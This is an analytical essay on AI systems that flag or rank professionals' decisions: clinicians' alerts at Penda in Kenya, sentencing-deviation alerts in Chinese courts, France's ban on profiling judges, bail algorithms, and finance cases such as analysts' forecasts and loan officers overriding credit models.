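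Nobody knows how much of the fall the ranking caused, because Penda had only just repaired its slow software and unreliable red windows, and it began the coaching and the ranking together. In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement, and clinicians still followed at least part of the advice in 77% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. Penda had presumably coached and ranked some of the same people a few weeks earlier, so the trial doesn't show that ranking was unnecessary. But an organisation could reasonably try reliable software and coaching before ranking anyone.

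### When a justified override counts as a failure

Penda used the rate to find clinicians who had missed alerts, skipped them or decided not to follow them, and coached all three groups. But the rate rises as much when a clinician rejects an alert for good reason as when they never read it.

In Penda's survey, one clinician complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another reported red alerts for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose. Each could either keep the treatment they thought right and accept a worse rate of red alerts, or change something to avoid the alert.

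This must have happened often, going by the blinded physicians' ratings. The physicians found no error in about a third of the visits left in red for treatment, over half of those left in red for diagnosis and two thirds of those left in red for the history.

A clinician can therefore reach a rate of zero only by receiving no false alerts or by obeying all of them. Suppose two clinicians each receive red alerts in 80 of their 400 visits, and 56 of the alerts are right. The first considers each alert, accepting 50 of the 56 right ones and rejecting 20 of the 24 false ones. That leaves 26 visits in red, a rate of 6.5%. The second obeys all 80 and has a rate of zero. The first has left six faults uncorrected and changed four sound decisions, while the second has changed 24 sound decisions and ranks higher. Some of those 24 changes may have been harmless, but the rate records neither the changes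 nor their effects.

### Differences that come from chance

Rankings also exaggerate small differences. Suppose 50 equally good clinicians each see 400 patients, and every visit has a 10% chance of ending with an unresolved flag. Their rates will still differ by luck. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far such figures spread around their average, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

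The five clinicians with the highest rates will average about 12.6%, and the five with the lowest about 7.4%. A manager who saw this gap of about 5 points between the top and bottom deciles might conclude that some staff ignore warnings far more often than others. In the next period, different people would be at both ends of the table.

Four hundred visits per person is a large sample for a ranking. Penda's clinicians with the tool had a median of 395 visits each over the 11 weeks of the 2025 study, or about 35 a week. If an organisation ranked the same 50 people on one week's work, the standard deviation would be about 5 points and the gap between the top and bottom deciles about 17.

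Chance does not explain the spread that Penda found. About a tenth of the clinicians had a rate of zero by the end, but a clinician whose true rate was the group's average of 20% would have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of leaving none of 35 visits in red. The clinicians differed, though perhaps in their patients, their way of writing or their willingness to comply. Penda randomised clinicians within each clinic because its clinics serve different populations, and a fair ranking would need a similar precaution.

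A threshold that allows for chance variation would be fairer than deciles, which always produce a bottom tenth even when everyone is doing well. In the example, a limit of 14.5%, three standard deviations above the average, would wrongly pick out fewer than one clinician in 500. Someone could then read a sample of cases from any clinician above the limit before deciding whether anything was wrong.

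### Measured reactions to ranking

The clearest evidence that ranking can harm professionals comes from a scheme that didn't use AI. *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being* (Reiff, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with 199 primary care doctors at UCLA Health, a US hospital system. Every doctor received a monthly email with a score for how much of the recommended preventive care, such as screening, their patients had completed. Some doctors also saw their rank among colleagues and a list of the top 25.

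After five months, the ranking had made no significant difference to how often doctors ordered preventive care. But job satisfaction was about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and burnout about 0.6 higher, among the ranked doctors than among those who saw only their own score. The drop in satisfaction lasted at least four months after the emails stopped. Reiff and colleagues found no sign that the drop depended on a doctor's initial score, so the resentment was apparently not confined to doctors near the bottom. A year later, 68% of the doctors who had received the ranking alone opposed bringing it back. One doctor objected to publishing the data "as if we are all being ranked/valued according to this metric".

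In a third group, the clinics' leaders were also trained to support their doctors. Satisfaction and burnout in this group did not differ significantly from levels in the group without rankings. Doctors who received only the ranking had reported feeling less supported by their leaders, which suggests that they objected partly to what the emails implied about management.

Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, found no such harm. They used an earlier trial in which monthly emails told clinicians whether they were a "top performer" at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. The emails improved prescribing, and after 18 months the 201 clinicians who answered a survey were about equally satisfied with their jobs whether or not they had received them. The result was precise enough to rule out a drop of 0.32 points on a five-point scale,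 which the researchers had set as the smallest that mattered.

Doctor and colleagues suggest that the two findings differ because the clinicians in their study fully controlled what the emails measured, nobody published the clinicians' results, and any number of them could be top performers. Nobody has tested these features separately. Penda's scheme only partly matched them. It sent each clinician their own rate, but only a tenth of clinicians could be in the best decile, and none could control how many false flags the software raised.

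### How Penda's clinicians responded

At the end of the 2025 rollout, 36 of the 57 clinicians with alerts answered Penda's anonymous survey. All said AI Consult improved care, and 75% said it did so substantially. They had been through the ranking, so their answers are evidence against widespread anger over it. But the survey asked about the tool, not the ranking, and the 21 who didn't reply may include clinicians who had disengaged. NPR describes another Penda clinician, Njeri, who welcomed the feedback, including being told "you're on the right track".

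Survey respondents also complained about too many prompts and advice that kept changing. A red alert appeared at the first check in 35% to 45% of visits, so a clinician with 35 visits a week would see one in at least a dozen. Alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because they see so many, would be unsurprising at that volume. Fatigue raises the "left in red" rate, so a manager may blame the clinician for a problem that the software's threshold created.

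*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports how 42 Penda staff, including 26 clinical officers and 10 managers, described the first, on-request version of AI Consult in interviews and group discussions. Seven recalled early fear or scepticism, including a worry that the tool would replace them. Trust grew with training and help from colleagues, and use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Twenty said the tool usefully complemented their own judgement, and eight said they learned from it. Nine thought it could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them time they would have spent seeking second opinions from colleagues.

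These are reactions to voluntary advice, before Penda introduced automatic red alerts or ranking. Clinicians' ratings of the tool's individual responses offer a rough comparison. With the first version, which gave advice on request, 0.5% of the ratings were negative. With the second, which gave criticism unasked, 5.5% were negative, and the weekly figure stayed between 4% and 7% after the faults of the first fortnight. Most clinicians evidently still liked what they read. Part of the increase must come from the fact that clinicians who requested advice already wanted it.

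The first version also had an option called "How's my documentation?", which rated the clinician's notes. In September 2024, the month Penda introduced it, clinicians used it in only 1% of the visits in which they consulted the AI. They may not have known about it yet, or they may have wanted help with the patient more than a rating of their notes.

### Predicted reactions

Most other research records how people expect to feel. A review of such work, *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, found five studies that reported concern about losing control over clinical decisions and four that reported a possible gain, especially for less experienced doctors. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, most of the seven hospital doctors interviewed had no strong concerns. These studies cover medical AI in general,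 so they provide little evidence about a system that reports on its users.

Research on how people respond to workplace tracking is mixed. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about negative judgement. However, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites findings that electronic surveillance provokes resistance, which is associated with stronger intentions to behave badly at work. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) calls the experimental record contradictory and notes that hypothetical scenarios rarely recreate the pressure of real-time evaluation.

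Some of the disagreement may depend on whether a person eventually sees the data. Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred tracking without human observers, and a dashboard makes the manager an observer. The loss of context may matter too. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers and argue that this "decontextualization" affects whether people comply with surveillance or resist it. A percentage, for example, leaves out the clinician's good reason for giving the vomiting patient an injection.

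### Writing and deciding for the critic

People may change their work for an AI judge without resenting it. In the caption experiment, Almog, Lippman and Martin told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade them and 103 that a graduate student would. Those expecting ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94), and pasted in text about twice as often as the others. Human and AI graders both rated their captions slightly worse than the other group's at the same length. These were online workers competing for $1 bonuses, and a doctor has stronger reasons to write accurately. But a doctor's critic may also reward length directly, by objecting to whatever the note leaves out.

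Decisions can also shift. From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye publicly overturned it if it was wrong. Overturning an "in" call normally settles the point. Overturning an "out" call is more awkward, because the call has already stopped play and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared tennis officials' original calls in 109 matches without Hawk-Eye challenges and 589 with them. Under review, officials were 8.6 percentage points more likely to call a ball in when it had landed up to 20 mm out, and 4.1 points less likely to call it out when it had landed up to 20 mm in. Their overall accuracy near the line did not fall. They had apparently shifted towards the mistake that was less troublesome to have corrected.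 Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, so other differences between the matches could have contributed to the shift. However, officials also tended to avoid repeating a type of error after a public reversal in the same match, which supports this explanation.

The number of errors can therefore stay the same while the harm they do grows. In the researchers' calculation, the officials' shift made review less valuable than it otherwise appeared if an uncorrected "in" error did more than about four times as much harm as an uncorrected "out" error. A medical critic that flags missing tests more readily than needless ones could similarly push doctors into ordering too many. Hawk-Eye is almost always right about the ball, so officials had little reason to fear being wrongly flagged. Clinicians do have reason to fear this, which may make them more defensive.

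To check whether staff are writing notes to satisfy the AI critic, an organisation can look for red alerts that turn green when only the wording changes and the tests, diagnosis and medicines stay the same. Some of these edits will be honest additions, but a sudden rise in them after ranking begins would be suspicious. Longer notes are weaker evidence, because in Penda's study the median note grew by about 100 characters in the group with alerts and about 90 in the group without.

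Phrases from the AI's advice may also start to appear in the notes. In the randomised trial, clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel that preferred their notes may sometimes have been grading the AI's text. Another warning sign is that the critic raises fewer flags while blinded reviewers find as many errors as before, or more errors of a kind the critic seldom flags. The organisation can run a second critic from a different developer in shadow mode on the same records. If only the visible critic's flags decline, staff have probably adapted to it. A stronger check is to have another clinician examine some patients, as Abaluck and colleagues did in Kano, though few clinics could afford to do this often.

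### Choosing who sees the flags

Private flags give professionals the least reason to obey advice they think is wrong. They suit experienced staff and any critic whose false-flag rate is still uncertain. The organisation must make sure that managers can't look up names later, for example by deleting the names after a short period. If it opens old records after promising privacy, staff will treat every later flag as public. The main argument against privacy is that it doesn't protect patients from someone who closes every alert unread.

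Pooling the flags without names helps the organisation correct both its staff and its software. If most clinicians reject the same alert, the alert may be wrong or the clinic may lack the recommended drug. If many make the same mistake, they probably need training, and Time reports that Penda has ideas for training guides based on the AI's feedback. Pooling by clinic would often fail to hide individuals, though, because Penda's 57 clinicians with alerts worked across 15 clinics, about four per clinic, and a manager could often guess whose flags were in a clinic's total. Pooling by illness across all the clinics would hide individuals better.

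Managers need to know which clinicians ignored warnings when doing so could endanger patients, as with the infant in Nairobi whose low oxygen had triggered red alerts. They should see whole cases alongside any rate, with a record of whether the clinician opened the alert and why they rejected it. A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's verdict can then judge the original decision, and an override that the reviewer upholds should count in the clinician's favour. Penda's training sessions used cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Adding cases in which a clinician had rightly rejected one would teach staff that they are allowed to do so.

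Some organisations will want to use flags to discipline staff, and Chinese courts already send some alerts about judgments to the judges' superiors. A clinician who repeatedly dismisses correct warnings is dangerous, and an employer that recorded the warnings and did nothing would struggle to explain this to an injured patient. Where the law on monitoring workers allows it, a pattern of flags can justify opening an inquiry. The inquiry should rest on an independent review of the cases, because a flag does not prove an error. If employers penalised clinicians for the number of flags alone, the clinician with the vomiting patient would have a reason to prescribe tablets to avoid a flag.

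## Courts where departing from similar cases raises an alert

Some Chinese courts use past cases as the reference standard for sentencing because, unlike a clinic checking a flag about a drug, they have no guideline that fixes the exact answer for a particular theft. In Jiangsu province, the high court's software reads the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the judge's. The University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, explains that the software issues a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. A warning means the sentence is unusual. The judge may have made a mistake, or may have given weight to something not included in the software's prediction.

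### National rules and local software

Searching for similar cases is national policy in China. Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises guidance that the Supreme People's Court, the country's top court, issued in July 2020. Judges must search when the law on a point is unclear or unsettled, when a court president or division head tells them to, or when someone proposes sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee (a panel of its leaders). A case counts as similar if it resembles the present one in its basic facts, main point of dispute or legal issue.

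The judge searches four groups of cases in order and can stop at the first group that contains a match:

1. "Guiding Cases", which the top court selects and publishes
2. The top court's other model cases and judgments
3. Reference cases and judgments from the province's high court
4. Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court

Courts should follow a Guiding Case unless it conflicts with later law. They may consider other similar cases but don't have to follow them, and should prefer those from the previous three years.

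In a speech in November 2020, Yang Wanming, then a vice-president of the top court, described what happens after a judge searches for similar cases (Yang, 2021, *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*). The judge writes a report on the results. If the planned judgment agrees with the similar cases, the judge may decide the case directly. A new type of case goes to a meeting of judges, and a judgment that would differ significantly from similar cases goes to the adjudication committee. Departing from past cases therefore takes longer and involves more senior people, even in a court that has no alert software.

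National policy also lets court leaders intervene in some cases. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, explains that reforms from 2014 onwards ended their power to approve judgments in cases they hadn't heard. But they may still ask for a report on certain sensitive cases, including those that may conflict with an earlier ruling by the same court or a higher one. Under rules from 2021, they can also read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider, or send the case to the committee.

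The top court has asked for software that warns of unusual outcomes, but local courts have built the systems. Yang describes some that read the indictment and the trial record, predict the penalty, and warn the judge if the judgment departs too far from the prediction. In Jiangxi province, a platform identifies sensitive cases and sends them to a court leader, who must choose a response on the platform. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had software that automatically suggested similar cases, according to official figures cited in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Constant View") (Fan, 2024). The figure does not show how many courts issue alerts.

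Drawing on fieldwork, Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that some courts also require the judge to justify the departure to court leaders before going on, and that some platforms propose a "correction" to the draft. Luo doesn't say how many courts work this way.

### The case for treating like cases alike

The official aim, consistency between similar cases, is a serious one. Two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should not receive different sentences because they came before different judges, since they didn't choose the judge and can't change the judge's habits. People also need to predict how courts will apply the law. A lawyer can't advise a client to settle or plead guilty without some idea of what the court will do.

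Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), measured how much sentences varied between judges in nearly 50,000 Beijing criminal judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Most judges sentenced close to the average of their colleagues, but a few were consistently far from it, some for several kinds of offence. Which judge heard the case explained between 5% and 11% of the variation in sentences.

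If sentences for one offence have a standard deviation of 12 months, and Wu's figure of 5% to 11% is a share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), then the part that depends on the judge has a standard deviation of about 2.7 months (√0.05 × 12) to 4 months (√0.11 × 12). A fairly harsh judge and a fairly lenient one, each one standard deviation from the average, would differ by about five to eight months in prison for the same crime.

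An appeal can correct such a difference, but the defendant has to bring it and may wait in prison. An alert on a draft judgment comes before the sentence begins. The alert could also expose favours. Under the old system, which Papagianneas describes as opaque and prone to corruption, leaders could change a judgment before signing it. The Jiangxi platform records leaders' interventions, so it monitors supervisors as well as judges.

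However, consistency serves the court hierarchy as well as the defendant. An alert that protects defendants from erratic judges can also protect a court's leaders from judges they find inconvenient. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) reports that the top court promoted similar judgments for similar cases partly to supervise trials effectively. A commentator on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor argues that the main motive for the search rule is consistency within the administration, more than respect for precedent.

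### Pressure to conform

Luo reports that an official at one provincial high court described a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo concludes that the alerts discourage independent reasoning, and that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for cases to support it. Judges in one Jiangsu court complained of "multiple-choice justice" when talking about software that drafts judgments, so their remark is weaker evidence about alerts.

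Fan explains why a judge might comply even without an order. Courts score judges on measurable indicators, and the scores affect promotion, bonuses and whether they keep their posts. A judge who thinks only of their career will limit their own discretion and follow the formal standard, because this saves time and avoids blame. Fan compares this to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Judges likewise know that a court leader could open their files, even if the leader never does.

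A passage that Fan quotes from a 2021 book on Shanghai's courts goes further, describing guides to the required elements of each type of case as the standard for determining whether a judge has decided a case wrongly. A court that uses the guides this way reverses oversight.

The software also seems to have less power than its designers intended. In its own report, which Papagianneas analyses, the Jiangxi high court admits that some local courts made little use of the platform. It adds that lower judges were reluctant to use the platform to object when a higher court changed their rulings, and that higher judges disliked it when they did. The lower judges' fear of objecting probably has more to do with rank than with algorithms.

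None of these accounts measures how often an alert changes a judgment, or whether the change is an improvement. Luo does not report how many drafts were altered, and Papagianneas relies on official reports and explicitly makes no claim about effects on judges. A court could measure both by running a randomised comparison like Penda's and having senior judges rate the first and final drafts without knowing which had raised alerts.

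In March 2026, Zhang Jun, the president of China's top court, told the legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role in trials and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) presents this as a warning against relying on algorithms. Under this principle, a court can't blame its software for a bad judgment, but the alerts remain, as do the extra steps for a judge who departs from similar cases. A judge who is solely responsible for a decision can still have strong reasons to make the one the software predicted. The reforms that Papagianneas describes also give judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their decisions. This could encourage a judge to resist a bad suggestion, or to stay close to past cases because such decisions are easier to defend.

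### Why an unusual judgment may be right

Yang reports that the alert systems had a "warning accuracy rate" above 90% in trials, but does not explain how the courts measured it. If the rate measures how often the software correctly calculated the gap between a judgment and its own prediction, even a rate of 100% would not show that any of the flagged judges had made a mistake.

The first difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. Two thefts may involve the same sum and the same number of previous convictions, but one victim was a family that needed the money for an operation and the other was a company. Software that compares only the sums and the convictions will predict the same sentence for both. Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at 'Same Case, Same Judgment' in Criminal Cases"), argues that no two cases are identical, and that people who forget this will treat every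 difference between judgments as an injustice. Zhou distinguishes unjustified differences from those that keep punishment in proportion and do more justice to the individual case, a distinction that a deviation score doesn't capture. Luo adds that a court's internal authorities often decide what counts as similar, so they can influence which judgments look deviant without changing the law.

Past sentences may also be wrong. Suppose judges have been giving an average of 24 months for an offence that deserves 18, and the software uses this measure:

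Deviation = |sentence − predicted sentence| / predicted sentence

A judge who correctly gives 18 months deviates by 6/24, or 25%. With a threshold of 20%, the system alerts this judge but not a colleague who repeats the old mistake. If most judges then move back towards 24 months, their judgments become the next set of similar cases. After three years, the recent cases that judges are told to prefer will all come from the period of the alerts. The agreement among these cases will look like strong evidence for 24 months, although the alerts helped produce it.

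*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") describes a model trained on 460,486 records of published judgments to predict sentences and find those that were far too light or too heavy. Misuse of company funds was among the three offences most prone to unusual sentences. When the researchers looked for the reasons, they found an anomalous effect for one factor, whether the offender had used the money for business. If past judges had handled that factor badly, a model trained on their sentences would have learned to do the same. Legal experts checked two of the flagged cases, too few to estimate how many of the model's flags were right.

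Such software also treats a new legal argument as a fault. Fan draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for whom a judge must work out the purpose of a rule and may then need to extend, limit or correct it. Judges must respect earlier decisions, but that does not always mean copying them. The first judge to accept a good new argument necessarily departs from earlier cases. Yang's procedure gives new types of case a separate route, but a familiar type of case with a new argument may not qualify for it. In a later article, *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The Operation and Logic of Trial Management"), Fan (2025) warns that consistency with policy may replace coherence of legal principle.

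Wu's method avoids some of these problems because it compares judges over many cases. In the example with a standard deviation of 12 months, a single sentence four months above average is almost no evidence that the judge is unusually harsh. But over 100 comparable cases, the standard deviation of a judge's average due to chance is only 12/√100, or 1.2 months. An average four months above the others is then hard to explain by chance if the court assigns cases at random. Wu proposes correcting only the judges who are far from the collective average. That would be fairer than an alert on every unusual draft, though it still assumes that the majority is right. Reviewing an outlying judge's cases could test this assumption.

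Courts can also use software to check things that don't depend on past outcomes. Shanghai's courts are due to complete a new supervision system by the end of 2026, with about 240 kinds of alert for court staff. The Shanghai High Court's specification, *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, lists mostly faults of procedure and wording. One alert appears when a criminal judgment leaves out the defence lawyer's arguments, and another when it fails to tell the defendant about the right to appeal. A judge can confirm either by rereading the draft. Some others, such as those meant to make fines more uniform, are more like the Jiangsu system's.

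Low-risk alerts in the Shanghai system appear silently, while high-risk ones interrupt the judge. The judge marks each alert as helpful or unhelpful and can add what they did next, such as checking the point and making a change. The system tracks the share of helpful ratings for each type of alert, so repeated rejections count against the software. A helpful rating doesn't prove that the alert was right, and courts may be generous when rating alerts they built themselves. The specification partly allows for this by counting unhelpful ratings from other courts separately.

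### Comparing judges with outcomes

Bail research uses a different reference standard, because a US judge deciding on bail must predict what a defendant will do if released before trial, and later events can show whether the prediction was right. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used about 758,000 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the information available at the hearing, such as the charge and the criminal record.

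In a simulation of bail decisions, following an algorithm could have cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Judges would not have found these serious errors by comparing their decisions with one another's.

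Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants look equally risky on paper. A judge releases 70, of whom 14 (20%) fail to appear, and detains the other 30. An algorithm trained on the released group will predict that only six of the 30 would have failed to appear, which makes most of the detentions look unnecessary. But the judge may have detained those 30 for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. The data are consistent with any number of the 30 failing to appear, and if 18 would have, the judge was right to treat them differently.

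Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, which is possible because chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Say lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can have the algorithm remove the 10 it rates riskiest from the 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. All of these defendants were released, so the researchers know how they behaved. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 fail to appear, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges did. The method assumes that lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants and are about equally good at noticing what the file leaves out.

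The study also offers some support for comparing judges with their colleagues. When the researchers built a model to predict what judges would usually do, its decisions had better results than the judges' own. This was apparently in part because judges reacted to details of the particular case that had little bearing on the risk. An alert for unusual decisions might have helped with that, at least in bail, where researchers could check the alerts against what defendants later did.

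The New York judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, but the bail judges studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Like the New York study, the paper used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

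A count of overrides, like Penda's "left in red" rate, would not distinguish these two groups. A court that discouraged all overrides would prevent many mistakes but also lose the judgement of its best judges. If it could measure the results of overrides, it might give the successful judges more freedom and ask the others to reconsider before overriding.

Even in bail, the outcome reflects only part of the decision. A judge may release a defendant despite a moderate risk of missing court because jail would make them lose a job or the care of a child. A system that scores only missed court dates will count that release as an error if the defendant doesn't return. Sentencing is even harder to judge by outcomes, since no later event can show that 18 months was just and 24 was too much. Reoffending is some evidence about deterrence and rehabilitation, but very little about whether the punishment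 fitted the crime.

### France's ban on profiling judges

French law takes almost the opposite approach to China's. A justice reform of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. At the time, France was preparing to publish court decisions in bulk, and companies were already selling software that used past judgments to forecast results.

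The French Constitutional Council upheld the ban that month. It accepted the legislature's concern that using judgments to profile judges could lead to pressure on them or to litigants choosing courts strategically. Chance and case mix could also distort public profiles of judges, as they can distort rankings of clinicians.

Critics object that the ban hides real differences between judges from the people those differences affect. In 2016, the French lawyer Michaël Benesty compared rulings on orders to leave the country and found that some judges rejected far more appeals than others. This information is useful to migrants' lawyers and to anyone who wants to know whether the courts are impartial. Wu's study compared individual Beijing judges in the same way. A researcher who repeated it using the names in published French judgments would risk prosecution.

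The dangers the Constitutional Council described come mainly from attaching results to a named judge. A court could instead publish how widely its judges differ on comparable cases, without naming the judges, and have independent reviewers read cases from both ends of the range. Defendants would learn how much depends on which judge they get, and judges at either end would have a chance to show that their unusual decisions were right.

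## Finance: checking analysts, lenders, advisers and auditors

No later event can show that a prison sentence was right, but many financial judgements do meet a result. Companies report the earnings that analysts forecast, and borrowers repay or default. A firm can therefore often compare a professional's judgement with a model's and later compare both with what happened. Four uses of AI in finance involve a check of this kind:

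| What the AI examines | What it is compared with | Who usually receives the flag |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's earnings forecast | A machine's forecast for the same company | Investors and researchers |
| A loan officer's departure from a credit model | The terms the model recommended | The lender's managers |
| Staff messages and advice to clients | The firm's rules and the client's recorded needs | The compliance department |
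| An auditor's estimate | The AI's own estimate from the same file | The partner in charge of the audit |

### Machine forecasts as a measure of analysts' bias

Analysts forecast how much a company will earn per share. A forecast that turns out too high may reflect bad luck, so the error alone doesn't show bias. van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, used a different reference standard. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and treated its forecast as the unbiased one:

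Measured bias = analyst's forecast − machine's forecast

By this measure, analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also found that the companies with the most inflated forecasts were more likely to issue shares, which is when a high share price helps them most. The measure can flag a forecast before the company reports, but any flaw in the machine's forecast then counts as the analyst's bias.

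The worst such flaw is look-ahead bias, in which the model uses information that nobody had at the time. Suppose an analyst in early 2019 forecasts earnings of $5.00 a share for 2020, and the pandemic cuts them to $3.00. A model whose training data include 2020 has learned that such companies did badly that year, so it forecasts $3.50, and the analyst looks $1.50 too optimistic. A model limited to data available in early 2019 forecasts $4.90, which reduces the analyst's measured bias to $0.10. Look-ahead bias can also be harder to notice, for example when researchers give the model a predictor that other researchers discovered only years later.

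Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa argue in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (2025) that look-ahead bias explains the most striking result of the original study. In that study, a strategy of trading against the analyst errors that the random forest predicted earned 1.54% a month, or about 20% a year, more than its risk would explain. When Zhang and colleagues removed the look-ahead bias, the excess return vanished, and other machine-learning methods didn't restore it. Simple linear models forecast as accurately as the random forest, although the 2020 draft of the original paper had reported that such models did worse than the analysts. The lost profits show that the machine's corrections were worth much less to investors who had only the information available at the time, but they don't prove that analysts are unbiased.

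Even a properly made machine forecast can be a poor standard for judging whether an analyst is rational. The usual test of rationality is whether a forecaster's errors were predictable from what they knew, since a rational forecaster would have corrected them. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) applies such tests to machine forecasts of earnings and finds that forecasts can fail them without any error in reasoning. One cause is regularisation, a standard technique that gives less weight to weak signals so that the model doesn't fit random noise. It usually makes forecasts more accurate, but it leaves errors that someone with more data can predict. A careful analyst who discounts thin evidence may fail the test for the same reason.

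The random forest that van Binsbergen and colleagues built also depends on the analysts it is used to check, because their forecasts are among its most important inputs. If employers made analysts match the model's forecasts, it would soon be training on its own earlier output. Analysts did not see the flags in any of these studies, so the results don't show whether seeing them would improve analysts' forecasts. A firm that wants to test this should save the model's forecast on the day the analyst publishes, to rule out look-ahead bias.

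### Loan officers who override a credit model

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, a credit model recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons. From 2021 to mid-2023, the model made these decisions alone. The lender brought people back after regulators capped its interest rates and competition pushed it towards borrowers whom the data described less well.

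In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The loans made an average profit of 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI model's terms. But the officers' changes made about 43% of the loans less profitable, and the largest losses from those changes exceeded the largest gains.

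The model's profit is an estimate because nobody borrowed on its terms. Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. Yet the officers offered larger credit lines than the model (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), at lower interest (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17). The estimate is too low if borrowers would have found the model's smaller loans easier to repay, and too high if they would have gone to another lender to avoid 18% interest. The study also does not cover refused applicants, whose outcomes are missing, like those of detained defendants.

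Officers' overrides added more value when their notes recorded something the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help or an explanation for a lawsuit. Overrides added less value when the officer came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than colleagues, was working at the busiest hours, or asked for financial data that the model had already processed. The largest of these effects was about 1.5% of the amount lent.

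In July 2024, the lender began to rate officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Overrides based on new information then added more value, and those driven by personal ties or approval targets did less harm, but those driven by distrust of the model or tiredness did more.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment to test what happens when overriding a recommendation becomes easier. They worked with Credit2B, a company that recommends credit limits to suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. Suppliers often had to attach Credit2B's report to a credit decision, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. The researchers gave half of 428 suppliers a slider that changed both the recommended limit and the report, so a supplier could use its own judgement and still have matching paperwork.

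Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model's original limits by 18% more than the others did. Over the next two months, their payment defaults also fell by 13% more. The benefit came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider had more late payments from customers that several suppliers were competing for, but they also gained more orders, so they may have accepted the risk to win sales. The test was short, and one of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board, but the result is still evidence against making every override difficult.

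Loan officers may override better if they can see the model's reasons. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm. They varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of cases, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the rationale barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them notice when its reasons contradicted one another. Evaluators who saw it refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

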